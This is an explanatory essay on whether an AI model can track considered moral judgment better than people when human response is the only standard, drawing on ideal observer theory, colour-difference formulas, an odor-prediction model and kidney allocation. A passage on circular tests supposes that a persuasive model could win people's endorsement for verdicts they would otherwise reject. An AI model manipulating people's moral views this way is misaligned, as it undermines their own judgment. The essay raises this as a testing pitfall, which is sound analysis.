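# Testing whether an AI model tracks considered moral judgment better than people do, when human response is the only standard

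## What it means to test a moral instrument against human response

A moral instrument is a model, such as a language model, whose verdicts someone uses to estimate what people would judge about a moral question if they were informed, impartial and calm. An engineer can test whether a new thermometer is better than an old one by comparing both with a more accurate thermometer, but there is no similar standard for testing whether a model makes these estimates better than people do. Some philosophers deny that any moral fact lies behind people's considered responses, and those who believe in such facts still have to use somebody's judgment to find them. So whoever tests a moral instrument has to test it against human response, the thing it is supposed to improve on.

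Researchers can test a moral instrument against human response in three main ways. They can ask the same question twice and see whether the answers agree. They can compare a model's verdicts with those of a deliberating panel, a group that receives information, discusses a question and then judges it. Or they can show people the model's verdict, let them reconsider their own, and ask whether they now accept the model's. What these tests can establish depends on what moral correctness is.

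### Properties that depend on a response

A response-dependent property is one that a thing has because of how suitable observers would respond to it under suitable conditions. Colour is the usual example. On a response-dependent account, a disc is yellow because it would look yellow to people with ordinary eyesight in daylight. Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions*, describes such a disc and points out that both the disc and the observer have dispositions, since the disc tends to cause a sensation of yellow in him and he tends to respond to it in that way. The disc stays yellow in a dark cupboard because its colour depends on how it would look in daylight. Someone who sees it under a red lamp can get its colour wrong, even though human responses alone determine what its colour is. So it makes sense to ask whether a colour instrument can outperform a single observer.

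The best-known moral version is ideal observer theory, which Roderick Firth set out in 1952. Firth held that calling an act wrong means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, roughly with disapproval. His observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine everyone's experience, has no stake in the outcome, is dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. The definition requires knowledge only of non-moral facts because it would be circular if the observer also had to know which acts are wrong.

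David Lewis replaced the imaginary observer with us. In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, Lewis (2009) defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He asks, among other things, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. Anyone who runs a test faces both questions when deciding what a panel should know and who sits on it. Jurjako (2026), in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, gives a related account of reasons for action, in which a fact is a reason for a person to do something if and only if the person, when rational, is disposed to do it on the basis of that fact.

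All these theories specify idealising conditions, which give a response its authority, and a target response, which is the judgment people would give under those conditions. This structure is attractive partly because it eases an old puzzle that Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989) lay out in *Dispositional Theories of Value*. Moral judgments seem to express beliefs, but they also seem to have some necessary connection with motivation. Motivation requires desire, and believing something is different from wanting something. If a moral belief is a belief about what one would favour under suitable conditions, its connection with desire looks less mysterious.

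Many philosophers deny that morality is response-dependent. Derek Parfit, as Jurjako reads him, took truths about reasons to be necessary and independent of any mind, much like mathematical truths. Jaffro, in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, attacks the comparison with colour. The disc produces a perception in the viewer, whereas a responsible agent appreciates a moral reason in the light of many other moral considerations. *Moral Response-Dependence, Ideal Observers, and the Motive of Duty* (2004) addresses Nick Zangwill's charge that response-dependent theories cannot accommodate the motive of duty, which is the motive of doing something because it is right. On Jurjako's account of the exchange, Sun (2026), in *Why Endorse Response-Dependent Theories?*, doubts that explanation stops any less arbitrarily when reasons are grounded in our concerns than when they are grounded in independent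 facts.

Jaffro's objection weakens a close analogy with colour, but Smith and colleagues had already advised against resting the theory on one. A response that takes weighing and reflection is still a response, and people can give it under better or worse conditions. The other objections remain open, and no experiment with a model will settle them, so the whole inquiry is conditional. If moral correctness depends on how people would respond under idealising conditions, one can ask whether a model tracks those responses better than individuals do. If moral truth is independent of every response, the same tests may still produce evidence, because informed and calm judges may be better at finding that truth. But in that case the ideal judges could all be wrong, and a model that agreed with them would be wrong too.

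### Four parts of a moral judgment

An AI model could track moral judgment better than people do even when human responses set the standard, because the standard is how people would respond under idealised conditions. Nobody has ever judged a case with full information, so a person's actual answer is only fallible evidence of the target response. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, draws an optimistic conclusion from this: if the truth in some domain consists in facts about our attitudes, it would be easier for AI to discover, because what we would care about in counterfactual settings is verifiable. That seems half right. Researchers can give people more facts or more time and record how their answers change, but they can't give anyone all the facts, so they can't directly observe the fully informed response.

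A simple error model shows what can go wrong between the target and the answer. When person *j* judges case *i* at time *t*:

judgment(*i, j, t*) = target response(*i*) + shared bias(*i*) + personal deviation(*i, j*) + occasion noise(*i, j, t*)

Shared bias is the error that all or most judges have in common. Personal deviation is the stable difference between one person's judgment and the group's, so it averages to zero across the group. Occasion noise is the variation that appears when the same person answers the same question again.

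A parent leaves a ten-year-old at home alone for two hours. Anna, Ben and Carla rate how wrong this is, now and again a month later, from 0 (fine) to 100 (very seriously wrong). Suppose the target response is 30, but all three greatly overestimate how often strangers abduct children, and this adds 20 points to every rating.

| | Personal deviation | Noise, first time | First rating | Noise, second time | Second rating |
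|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | +8 | +5 | 63 | −3 | 55 |
| Ben | −10 | +2 | 42 | −4 | 36 |
| Carla | +2 | −4 | 48 | +1 | 53 |
| Average | 0 | +1 | 51 | −2 | 48 |

A researcher sees only the two columns of ratings. The 30 appears nowhere in the data, and neither does the 20.

Repeating a question isolates the noise in a judge's ratings. Subtracting Anna's second rating from her first gives 8, which is the difference between her two noise terms, because the target, the shared bias and her own severity cancel. Test-retest agreement, the closeness of the same judge's answers at two times, therefore measures only the noise. Anna could answer 58 every month and still be 28 points off the target.

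Averaging ratings over people cancels out personal deviations and most of the noise, but the average settles near 50 instead of moving towards 30. For a panel of *n* randomly chosen and independent judges, the expected squared error is the square of the shared bias plus the variance of personal deviation and noise divided by *n*. With a shared bias of 20 and standard deviations of 10 for personal deviation and 5 for noise, a single judge has a typical error of about 22.9 points. A panel of 25 reduces that to 20.1, and even a panel of thousands cannot get below 20. If the shared bias were only 2 points, a panel of thousands would reduce the typical error from a single judge's 11.4 or so to about 2. Averaging may therefore remove most of the error or very little of it, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone.

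A model can therefore beat most individuals without any moral insight. If it has learned to reproduce the group average, it will always answer 50, which is closer to the target than Anna or Carla usually gets. It won't usually beat Ben, because his leniency happens to offset half of the shared bias. He is the nearest to the target even though he is the furthest from the group, so a test that scored judges by agreement with the panel would rank him last. It would also rank a model that answers 35 below one that answers 50, although 35 is 5 points from the target and 50 is 20 points from it.

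Only a change in the conditions of judgment can expose the shared bias. If the three of them are given accurate figures on abduction and their average falls to 35, this exposes 15 of the 20 points, and the remaining 5 stay hidden until some further improvement shifts them. But a shift by itself shows only that the condition affects people's judgments, not that the new judgments are nearer the target. A frightening film about kidnappers would shift them too, in the other direction. One has to have decided already which conditions are idealising to count the figures as a correction and the film as a distortion.

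The model also assumes that its four parts add together, though a tired judge may be both noisier and more biased. It treats shared bias as specific to a group, so a panel from another country may have a different bias. Its most serious assumption is that each case has a single target response. *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (Egan, 2012) discusses the problem that dispositional theories face if people's dispositions do not converge. Suppose that Anna, fully informed and perfectly calm, would still be stricter than Ben. Then part of what the model counts as her personal deviation is not error, and averaging it out across the panel removes part of her moral outlook.

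### Reliability and validity

Psychologists and others who design measures distinguish reliability from validity. A measure is reliable to the extent that it gives the same result when what it measures has not changed, and valid to the extent that it measures what its users think it measures. A bathroom scale that always shows four kilos too many is reliable, but the weight it shows is wrong.

Reliability limits validity without guaranteeing it. Under the usual assumption that noise is random, a measure's correlation with its target can't exceed the square root of its correlation with itself on retest. If a person's ratings of a large set of cases correlate at 0.64 with the same person's ratings a month later, they can correlate at most at 0.80 with the target response, even without any bias. Human judgment is noisy, and software can return the same output for the same input, so a model has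 an obvious way to improve on people. But a program that printed "50" for every moral question would also have no occasion noise. Perfect consistency is easy to achieve in a moral instrument, and it supports no conclusion about the other two parts of the error, shared bias and personal deviation.

The same ceiling complicates the comparison with people. When a model disagrees with Anna's answer of 63, the error may be in the model or in the 5 points of noise in her answer that day. A researcher who treats her single answer as the reference standard, the accepted measure for scoring a new one, will mark down even a perfect model because it doesn't reproduce that noise.

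### Why idealise at all?

In *Why idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked why the responses of informed and calm people should count for more than anyone else's if moral correctness depends on human responses. His central illustration, which Sobel (2009) quotes at length in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, is a watch. A person who wants to know the time has good reason to charge the battery and clean the mechanism, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, then "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading", and the battery would not matter. In Enoch's view, people who ground value in responses are like the owner of that second watch, with no reason to improve the instrument unless they secretly believe in an independent fact for it to read. Jurjako (2026), in *Précis of the Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point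 of View*, writes that objectivists can say idealisation describes the conditions in which we gain access to independent reasons, while subjectivists have no such ready answer.

Enoch considers other reasons to idealise. One is that idealising yields the right verdicts, but many rival theories could do that too, and he wants a reason beyond the fit. Another is that people already trust better-informed judgments more. Enoch replies that they do so because they tacitly believe, perhaps falsely, in independent values. He concedes that his objection has less force against a philosopher who openly proposes to revise our ordinary notion of value and to keep idealising without that belief.

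Applied to testing, the objection is that a researcher who briefs a panel before asking for its verdict either is looking for a moral truth independent of human response or merely prefers one set of human responses to another.

Sobel's reply is the most useful here. He argues that information matters because a desire that rests on false beliefs is not really a desire for the thing as it is. He compares this to testing which ice cream a person likes best. The tester has people cleanse their palates between flavours, makes sure they are equally hungry each time, and varies the order. None of this presupposes a right answer, and the test can be run double-blind. It gives people an accurate impression of how each flavour tastes, which is an ordinary non-moral fact. Similarly, someone who condemns the parent of the ten-year-old in the belief that abductions are common is condemning a more dangerous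 act than the one that took place. People also prefer daylight to a red lamp for judging the disc's colour, without first finding out what colour it "really" is. Enoch did not accept Sobel's defence in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Even if Sobel's argument succeeds, it covers less than a moral instrument needs. He confines it to what is good for a person, though he thinks it extends to reasons for action. The need for accurate understanding justifies giving people facts, but it does not obviously justify asking them to be impartial or calm, since an angry person may understand perfectly well what happened. Full understanding may also be impossible, even in principle. Sobel had earlier argued that nobody could sample every possible first kiss, because after a few, a person could no longer experience another as someone who had never kissed anyone would. Lewis set a weaker standard,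 requiring only perfectly accurate powers of imagination, but no panel meets that either.

### When the standard is itself a moral judgment

Words such as "impartial" and "unbiased" raise a deeper difficulty. Suppose a researcher wants an unbiased panel and finds that most members judge a harm to their own children more severely than the same harm to a stranger's. Under some moral theories this is a bias, but under others parents owe their children special concern, and a judge who lacked it would be defective. The researcher cannot decide who is qualified to sit on the panel without taking a side in the dispute the panel is meant to settle. If "unbiased" just means "free of morally irrelevant influences", then the standard presupposes moral judgment, and a high score on the test shows agreement with whoever set it up.

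One response is to define each condition by a procedure that anyone could carry out. "Impartial" then means that the verdict stays the same when someone swaps the parties' names, "calm" means that the judge waits a week, and "informed" means that the judge can answer ten factual questions about the case. Firth's restriction to non-moral facts was an early step in this direction. A critic can inspect such a procedure, another team can repeat it, and the researcher can settle on it before anyone knows which verdict it will produce, as the ice-cream tester does. But deciding what to swap is still a moral choice. Swapping "Smith" and "Jones" is harmless, but swapping "her daughter" and "a stranger" reopens the dispute about what impartiality requires.

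Another way out is for the researcher to ask the judges themselves what counts as a bias. If Carla rates an act more harshly when the offender has a foreign name, and then says that the name should have made no difference, her first rating was a mistake by her own standards. Proposals to correct people's judgments with AI depend on errors of this sort. In *The artificial moral advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu describe a related system, modelled on Firth's ideal observer, that is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent but takes account of the user's own principles and values. Horne, a Cambridge philosopher who thinks that a single person has many possible ideal selves, goes further and leaves the actual self completely free to choose which of them has authority.

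Letting each person's own standards determine what counts as an error is probably the best answer to the charge of smuggled morality, but it has problems. People may have no settled standards of error, or several that conflict. Their standards may also protect their mistakes. For example, a man who regards all statistics as propaganda will not count ignorance of them as a defect in his judgment. It is also not obvious why a person's views about how to judge should always overrule the judgments themselves. Someone who believes in treating like cases alike, and finds that this would require giving up a firm conviction about promises, might reasonably decide that the cases were never alike. And if each person's standards fix that person's target, the panel average no longer estimates any particular person's target.

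A more modest approach is to try several reasonable sets of conditions, accepting that none is uniquely correct. If judges who have read the figures average 35, judges who have read them and waited a week average 33, and judges who have read them and argued with one another average 37, the choice of conditions hardly matters, and a model that answers 35 matches a definite target. If the three averages were 35, 60 and 15, there would be no single target for this case, and no model's answer could be called correct. Agreement across conditions falls short of proof, since all the conditions may leave the same bias in place. But comparing them at least shows which cases can provide a meaningful test.

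The tests in these examples are circular, meaning that the standard already depends on the thing under test or on the judgment the test was meant to check. Choosing an "unbiased" panel by its moral opinions is circular, and so is scoring a model against a panel whose members used that model to prepare. Approval after the fact is an especially weak safeguard. Almost everyone who completes a sect's induction course says it opened their eyes, because the course produces both the beliefs and the approval of the course. A persuasive model could do the same on a smaller scale. It could win reflective endorsement, in which people accept a verdict after seeing it and reconsidering their own, for verdicts they would have rejected if they had approached the question any other way. Researchers can guard against some of this by settling the panel's membership and briefing in advance and keeping the model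 away from both. But they can't keep the model away in a test of endorsement, because people have to see its verdict before they can endorse it.

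## How instruments for colour and smell were tested against human observers

Textile firms have used instruments to judge colour for more than fifty years, and in 2023 machine-learning and smell researchers published a model that describes how molecules smell. In both fields the standard is how things look or smell to people, as it would be for a moral instrument if moral correctness is response-dependent. Researchers were still able to test whether an instrument did better than a person, and in some tests it did not.

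### From measured light to a predicted difference

A dyer matching a customer's shade needs to know whether a new batch looks close enough to the sample. The dyer first uses a spectrophotometer to measure how much light each piece of cloth reflects at every wavelength. Software multiplies those measurements by the spectrum of a standard lamp and by each of three sensitivity curves, then adds up the results for each curve to give three numbers per piece of cloth, X, Y and Z.

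The three curves describe the standard observer, a statistical person the International Commission on Illumination (CIE) defined in 1931. They come from experiments in which people looked at a small field with a coloured light in one half and adjusted a mixture of red, green and blue light in the other half until the halves looked the same. Westland and Pan (2017) explain that two samples with equal X, Y and Z values will match for an average observer under the standard lamp.

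Most batches do not match exactly, and X, Y and Z are a poor guide to how large a mismatch looks. In 1942 David MacAdam published about 10,000 matches that a single observer had made around 25 colours. As Luo (2002), in *Development of colour-difference formulae*, describes the results, the same visible difference could correspond to a distance ten times as large in the green region as in the blue. Colour scientists therefore looked for a formula that would turn the measurements into one number, ΔE, that grows in step with the difference people see. The CIE's formula of 1976, CIELAB, first converts X, Y and Z into three new coordinates:

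*L\** = 116 *f*(*Y/Yₙ*) − 16

*a\** = 500 [*f*(*X/Xₙ*) − *f*(*Y/Yₙ*)]

*b\** = 200 [*f*(*Y/Yₙ*) − *f*(*Z/Zₙ*)]

The subscript *n* marks the values of a reference white, and *f* is the cube root, except for very dark colours. *L\** is lightness, *a\** runs from green to red and *b\** from blue to yellow. The predicted difference is the straight-line distance between the two samples:

Δ*E* = √(Δ*L\**² + Δ*a\**² + Δ*b\**²)

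If a batch is 1 unit lighter than the sample, 2 units redder and 2 units yellower, ΔE is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3.

CIELAB was only roughly right, so later formulas split a colour difference into lightness, chroma (how far a colour is from grey) and hue, and divide each part by its own weight. To set the weights, researchers show a panel many pairs of samples, and each observer rates the difference in a pair against the steps of a grey scale. The researchers average the ratings to get a visual difference, ΔV, for each pair, then choose the weights that make the formula's ΔE follow ΔV as closely as possible. In the CMC formula, which became a textile standard, the divisor for chroma rises from about 0.64 for greys to 3.4 for vivid colours, so the same measured step in chroma counts roughly five times as much near grey as it does in a bright red.

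The question observers are asked also matters. Luo distinguishes perceptibility data, in which people report how large a difference looks, from acceptability data, in which they decide whether a match is good enough to sell. The CIE fitted its formulas only to perceptibility data, because production costs and customers' opinions influence what people judge acceptable.

### Formulas against colourists

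Before instruments were used, trained colourists passed or failed each batch by eye, and they disagreed a good deal. In a 1953 study, eight colourists assessed 287 pairs. A later analysis, which Westland and Pan cite, found that they rejected 24.5% of the acceptable pairs and passed 13.3% of the unacceptable ones.

Only the assessors' collective verdict can settle whether a sample should have passed, so Keith McLaren, a British colour chemist, used it to measure wrong decisions. A sample counts as a pass if more than half of the assessors accept it. The researcher sets a limit for ΔE, the colour difference calculated by the formula, and counts a wrong decision whenever the formula's result differs from the majority verdict. The limit is chosen to give the fewest wrong decisions. This favours the formula somewhat, because colourists can't adjust their own strictness after seeing the majority's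 verdicts.

At first, the instrument did worse than experienced colourists. McLaren (1970) estimated from four independent investigations how often an experienced colourist would wrongly reject an acceptable sample, and tested seven formulas against three sets of visual judgments. The Adams–Nickerson formula, a forerunner of CIELAB, was consistently the best, but using it would have increased the number of wrong decisions, entirely through more wrong rejections. A firm might accept that increase if redyeing a good batch costs less than losing a customer over a bad one. A count of a moral instrument's errors should also separate the two kinds, because wrongly condemning people and wrongly excusing them do different harm.

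Three years later Jaeckel ran a much larger comparison. He tested the predictions of twenty formulas against over 37,000 pass/fail decisions on 854 textile patterns around twelve colours, about 43 decisions for each pattern. He left out patterns that nearly everyone had accepted or rejected, which made the test harder because every judge does well on easy cases. The best formulas did significantly better than assessors who were too severe or too lenient, and no worse than assessors of correct severity.

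An assessor's severity is a personal deviation from the group's average, so Jaeckel's result looks like the advantage that any good estimate of that average has over someone stricter or more lenient. It is not evidence that the formulas could distinguish shades more finely than a well-calibrated person. The advantage is useful to a dye house, where one strict assessor can repeatedly reject good cloth, but it depends on treating the group's average as correct.

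Experts' judgments do not always fall near the middle of the group. *Instrumental Colour Assessment* describes a test in which 56 laboratory and factory workers compared fourteen samples of face powder with a standard. The six professional colour matchers rejected between 10 and 13 samples each, while the others rejected at most 9, and one rejected none. Two of the samples had exactly the same composition as the standard, so the two professionals who rejected 13 must each have rejected at least one sample that was identical to it. Without knowing the composition of the samples, one might have mistaken the professionals' strictness for a better ability to see colour differences.

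By one firm's account, formulas later beat the best individuals too. At the thread maker J. & P. Coats, Roderick McDonald had eight professional colourists judge over 600 pairs of polyester thread and a single observer judge more than 8,000, then fitted a formula, JPC79, to the data. Steder (2012), in *A formula for evaluating colour differences for thread sewn into fabric samples*, writes that in commercial use JPC79 made fewer wrong decisions than the best colour matcher in a group at Coats. Because the formula was based on the company's own judgments, the result shows that it applied that firm's standard more reliably than any one employee did, though another firm's buyers might have used a different standard.

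### One scale for formulas and people

Pass/fail counts discard information, since a formula that misses the limit by a hair is scored like one that misses it by a mile. Researchers who compared ΔE with ΔV directly used several statistics, and Luo notes that different ones could favour different formulas. Since 2007 many have used STRESS, short for standardised residual sum of squares:

STRESS = 100 × √[ Σ(Δ*Eᵢ* − *F*Δ*Vᵢ*)² / Σ(*F*Δ*Vᵢ*)² ], where *F* = ΣΔ*Eᵢ*² / Σ(Δ*Eᵢ*Δ*Vᵢ*)

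The sums run over all the pairs of samples. *F* puts the two sets of numbers on the same scale, and STRESS measures how far they still disagree. A score of 0 means that they are exactly proportional, and higher scores are worse. Nothing in the calculation requires the predictions to come from a formula. A person's ratings can take the place of ΔE, as in this example with three pairs:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | STRESS |
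|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel average | 1 | 2 | 3 | |
| Formula | 2 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| First observer | 1 | 3 | 2 | 37 |
| Second observer | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

The formula beats the first observer, who gets two of the pairs in the wrong order. The second observer scores perfectly although every rating is twice the panel's, because *F* removes any constant multiple. STRESS therefore doesn't penalise an observer whose ratings are all too high by the same factor, but a pass/fail test does. If anything rated above 3 were rejected, the second observer would reject two of the three pairs and the panel would reject none. The choice between the two scores would matter a great deal for a moral instrument, because a judge who ranks offences exactly as the panel does but doubles every sentence is a good guide to which of two acts is worse, but not to how long anybody should spend in prison.

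Melgosa, Nobbs and colleagues (2016), in *Recommended Method for Evaluating the Performance of Colour-Difference Formulae*, recommend the index for the CIE. They note that it can test whether two formulas differ significantly, and measure how much an observer varies between sessions and how much observers differ from one another. Melgosa, García and colleagues (2011), in *Notes on the application of the standardized residual sum of squares index*, warn that no single number captures all of that variability. They also strongly discourage fixing *F* at 1, as some researchers had done, because the score then depends on which set of ratings comes first.

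Judged this way, formulas have improved. In TU Berlin's *Performance (STRESS values) for small colour difference data (SCD)*, CIELAB scores between 33 and 52 on five sets of judgments, and CIEDE2000, the formula the CIE now recommends for small differences, scores between 19 and 30. Showing that CIEDE2000 beats a person would also require scores for individual observers on the same pairs. The figures overstate how well it would do on new data, because its designers fitted it to four large data sets that appear to be among those five. Luo found it encouraging that CIEDE2000 predicted one set of judgments from Leeds better than a formula developed there, but that set was one of the four, and both formulas had been fitted to it.

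### The principal odor map

Smell was a harder problem because nobody could satisfactorily predict a molecule's smell from its structure. Molecules with almost the same structure can smell quite different, and very different molecules can smell alike. Lee, Mayhew and colleagues (2023), in *A principal odor map unifies diverse tasks in olfactory perception*, trained a model to make this prediction. Their preprint, *A Principal Odor Map Unifies Diverse Tasks in Human Olfactory Perception* (2022), describes in detail how they tested it.

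The model was trained on about 5,000 molecules from two catalogues of flavours and fragrances, with descriptions such as "creamy" and "grassy". It is a graph neural network, which represents a molecule as a set of atoms joined by bonds and learns which arrangements go with which words. Its last layer predicts the words, and the layer before that gives each molecule a position relative to all the others. These positions make up the map in the paper's title.

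To test the model, the team chose 400 molecules that were new to it and differed in structure or smell from everything in the training set. At the Monell Chemical Senses Center in Philadelphia, a panel of at least 15 people smelled each molecule twice and rated how well each of 55 words described it. The panellists had trained with reference smells for every word. They qualified by describing 20 common smells sensibly and repeating their own ratings with a correlation above 0.35. That threshold is low, but averaging across panellists reduced the noise in individual ratings, and the panel's mean ratings correlated at 0.80 between the two rounds. Because reliability limits validity, even a perfect model could reach a correlation of only about 0.89 with the panel's mean ratings from a single round.

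The team dropped 80 of the 400 molecules, mainly because they smelled too faint or the samples were contaminated, and tested the model on the remaining 320 without retraining it. For 53% of these molecules, the model's profile was closer to the panel's mean than the median panellist's was. A random forest, an older kind of model, trained on the same data did so for 41%. When scored by word instead of by molecule, the new model beat the median panellist on 32 of the 55 words. It did well on "garlic" and "fishy", which depend on recognisable chemical groups, and fell outside the human range only on "musk", a smell that at least five unrelated classes of molecule share. Panellists also agreed poorly about musk, perhaps because people differ genetically in how they perceive it.

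The figure of 53% is only slightly above the 50% or so that an ordinary panel member would score, since about half of the panel does better than the median panellist on any molecule. With 320 molecules, chance would move the figure by nearly three points in either direction. This supports a tie, and Lee and colleagues write that the model performs "roughly on par with the median human panelist". A tie is still remarkable, because the model worked only from the molecule's structure while the panellists smelled the sample. Each panellist also has a small advantage over the model if their own ratings are included in the mean.

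The Monell Center's press release, *A Step Closer to Digitizing the Sense of Smell* (2023), claims more than the abstract in *Science*, which claims a win only over the median panellist. The press release's headline says that the model "Describes Odors Better than Human Panelists", and its text says that the model predicted the group's average better than "any single panelist in the study", impurities aside. It supports this with the same 53%, this time against "the average panelist". A model could beat the middle of the panel slightly more often than not and still lose to the best panellist by a wide margin. It could also just about beat every panellist overall, if different panellists did well on different molecules. Settling the matter would require each panellist's score over all 320 molecules.

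### When the panel smelled something else

Purchased chemicals are rarely pure, and a trace of a pungent contaminant can mask the smell of the named molecule. The team therefore checked 50 of the samples by gas chromatography, which separates a mixture into its components, and an analyst smelled each component as it came out. The named molecule produced the smell in 12 samples, both it and contaminants contributed in 16, and contaminants alone produced it in 18. The cause remained unclear in 4. Jane Parker, who led these checks, mentions only "a few samples with significant impurities" in the press release, though contaminants affected the smell of 34 of the 50. The team removed 26 molecules with known or suspected contamination from the test.

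The panel rated one of the samples as buttery. The analysis traced the smell to diacetyl, a well-known buttery compound left over from manufacture. The panellists had described the sample correctly, but they were smelling the diacetyl rather than the molecule being tested. A researcher could therefore discard the rating because of a chemical fact, without preferring the model's answer to the panel's.

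Such a check can still go wrong if researchers look for contamination only where the panel and the model disagree, because they would then remove the model's apparent errors but keep the cases where it matched the panel by luck. Lee and colleagues estimated that cleaner samples would have improved the model's performance in 6 of the 50 cases they examined, worsened it in 6 and left it unchanged in 21. The other 17 were undecidable. By these estimates, contamination did not systematically help or hurt the model.

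### From single molecules to mixtures

Most everyday smells are mixtures, and later work has moved on to them. Satarifard, Sisson and colleagues (2026), in *A semantic-based community model for high-fidelity tuning of olfactory mixture distances*, ran an open competition to predict how different two mixtures smell to people. Twenty-six teams trained models on 507 pairs and spent about three months improving them, with regular feedback on a practice set of 46 pairs. The organisers then scored the models on another 46 pairs, all unseen. An average of the six best models reached a correlation of 0.57 with the human ratings. A version that used only features based on words for smells reached 0.61, and 0.54 on 50 pairs that the researchers designed afterwards.

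The team estimated the ceiling by splitting each person's repeated ratings in half and comparing the halves, so that readers could compare the model's accuracy with people's own consistency. The models overestimated the distance between mixtures that smelled nearly alike and underestimated it for mixtures that smelled very different. They were most accurate in the range with plenty of training examples. A moral instrument with the same bias would be accurate on ordinary cases but would pull extreme ones towards the average, and a high overall correlation might hide this error.

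### Which of these conditions moral tests can meet

These tests were informative because the researchers controlled the conditions under which people viewed or smelled the items, and the better studies used items that were new to the instrument. The panels' average ratings were also steady, and the researchers could examine the stimulus without asking anyone's opinion of it.

Researchers who study moral judgment can partly imitate the controlled conditions of a colour laboratory. They can fix what people read, in what order and for how long, much as the laboratory fixes the lamp and the grey background. But their results then hold only for those conditions. Luo points out that colour-difference formulas apply only under the reference conditions for which the CIE defined them. When Steder had people judge thread sewn into fabric, instead of wound on cards side by side, the differences they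 saw changed significantly, and the formulas had to be adjusted to predict them. A short written dilemma is like the thread on the card, so anyone who wants to use a model's verdicts in a hospital or a family quarrel would have to test it again on cases of that sort.

It is harder to guarantee that a moral case is new to a model than that a molecule is. A chemist can measure how far a molecule's structure is from everything in a training set. A newly written moral case may be an old one with different names, and a language model has probably read the old one and a great deal of argument about it. Deciding whether two cases are morally the same takes moral judgment, so there is no neutral measure of novelty. However, one test from the smell research could also be used for moral cases. The researchers had their model find 41 sets of three molecules in which it predicted that the two with less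 similar structures would smell more alike, and panellists generally agreed. A moral model could likewise pick out pairs of cases that look very different but that it predicts people will judge the same way, before anyone has asked them. Success would be hard to explain by memory or similar wording.

Researchers can measure a moral panel's stability by asking it the same questions again, but training it the way the smell panel was trained would cause a problem. The smell panel's members sniffed reference samples until they used "musty" and "musky" in the same way, and the team turned away applicants whose descriptions of common smells were not reasonable. Hardly anyone objects to this, because people who disagree about musk can still agree on what the word means. Training a moral panel on reference cases until everyone used "wrong" in the same way would teach it which acts are wrong, so the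 test would be circular even if the members really agreed. Researchers could perhaps train people only on factual and procedural words, such as "consented" or "foreseeable", but even these words are partly moral.

The check on the stimulus has a partial counterpart in moral judgment. Anna, Ben and Carla's exaggerated fear of abduction contaminated the case of the ten-year-old much as diacetyl contaminated the sample. Researchers can ask them factual questions about the case and set aside the ratings of people who got it wrong, without looking at how harsh those ratings were. This works for plain errors of fact, but not for features that people notice correctly and weigh differently. Diacetyl is a contaminant because everybody knew which molecule the experiment was about, and it wasn't diacetyl. But the judges may be disagreeing about whether the parent's poverty is a contaminant in the case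 or an essential part of it.

### Who is the normal observer?

Colour testing also relies on a rule about who may take part. According to Westland and Pan, about 8% of men have a colour vision deficiency, and some pairs of colours that look very different to other people look the same to them. Researchers leave these men out of a panel of normal observers. A critic can object that no such rule exists for moral judges, because people don't agree on who has normal moral judgment.

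The usual justification for the colour rule strengthens the objection. If a man insists that a red thread and a green thread match, someone can shuffle the threads behind a screen and ask other people to sort them. Those people will sort the threads the same way every time, and a spectrophotometer will confirm that the two piles differ. He can see from this that he is missing something, without accepting anyone's opinion about colour. A woman who thinks there is no moral difference between killing someone and letting them die can already sort such cases reliably, as other people can. She denies that the difference matters, and a sorting test gives no evidence about that.

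One reply is that colour science has no natural normal observer either, and the CIE constructed one partly by convention. Steder describes how it converted the real red, green and blue lights of the experiments into imaginary ones to avoid negative values, and made one of the three curves identical to an existing measure of brightness. In 1964 it added a second standard observer for wider fields of view. Industry uses the 1931 observer even though researchers report that it underestimates brightness at the violet end of the spectrum, and individual people's sensitivity varies significantly around it. If a partly conventional observer is good enough to test colour instruments, the reply goes, a panel chosen by an openly stated rule, such as a random sample of a country's adults, ought to be good enough to test an AI model's moral judgment.

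The reply is right about testing. A colour match always comes with conditions, such as "for the 1931 observer under this lamp", and a moral test could likewise report that the model came closer than 70% of individuals to the average of a particular group who had read a particular briefing. Such a result would be precise, and other teams could repeat it. Choosing a standard by convention is also harmless when the candidates nearly agree. Most people with ordinary colour vision give similar matches, so choosing one average over another seldom turns a match into an obvious mismatch. Researchers can find out whether two reasonably chosen moral panels would agree as closely by running both on each question.

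The convention gives no reason to defer to the result. Buyers and sellers of cloth accept the standard observer because they want to agree on a shade and care little which nearby shade they agree on. A buyer with unusual eyes loses almost nothing by going along with it. The woman who rejects the distinction between killing and letting die wants to know whether other people are right, not just to agree with them, and a model's close match to the panel's average gives her no reason to think they are.

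## Kidney allocation: modelling people who change their answers

Researchers can also train a model on one person's judgments and use it to estimate what that person would say under better conditions. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, propose this for decisions about who should receive a kidney. A transplant surgeon told them he once had to make such a decision at 3 a.m., after a car crash had killed a donor. He was groggy, had only a few minutes and no time to read his patients' charts, and presumably liked some of them more than others. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would give him a model trained on his own choices in hundreds of cases and corrected for ignorance, confusion and bias. He could be more confident if its prediction matched his inclination, and would have a reason to think again or ask for help if it didn't.

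Such a model estimates what the surgeon himself would think with a clear head, so using it doesn't require him to defer to a panel's average. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg treat such judgments only as evidence that an act is right or wrong, and don't claim that the judgments make it so.

### From a survey to a predicted judgment

The researchers first ask members of the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features of a patient should affect who gets a kidney, and which should not. They then remove duplicates, clarify vague answers and add features that ethicists have proposed. Because this editing could introduce the researchers' own opinions, they show the revised list to new participants, who can object to it or add to it. This produces separate lists of the features people consider relevant, irrelevant and controversial.

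In the team's early surveys, the vast majority of participants agreed that race, gender, religion, wealth and political beliefs should not affect who gets a kidney. Almost all agreed that urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of a successful transplant should count. They were divided about criminal records, mental health and the number of people who depend on the patient.

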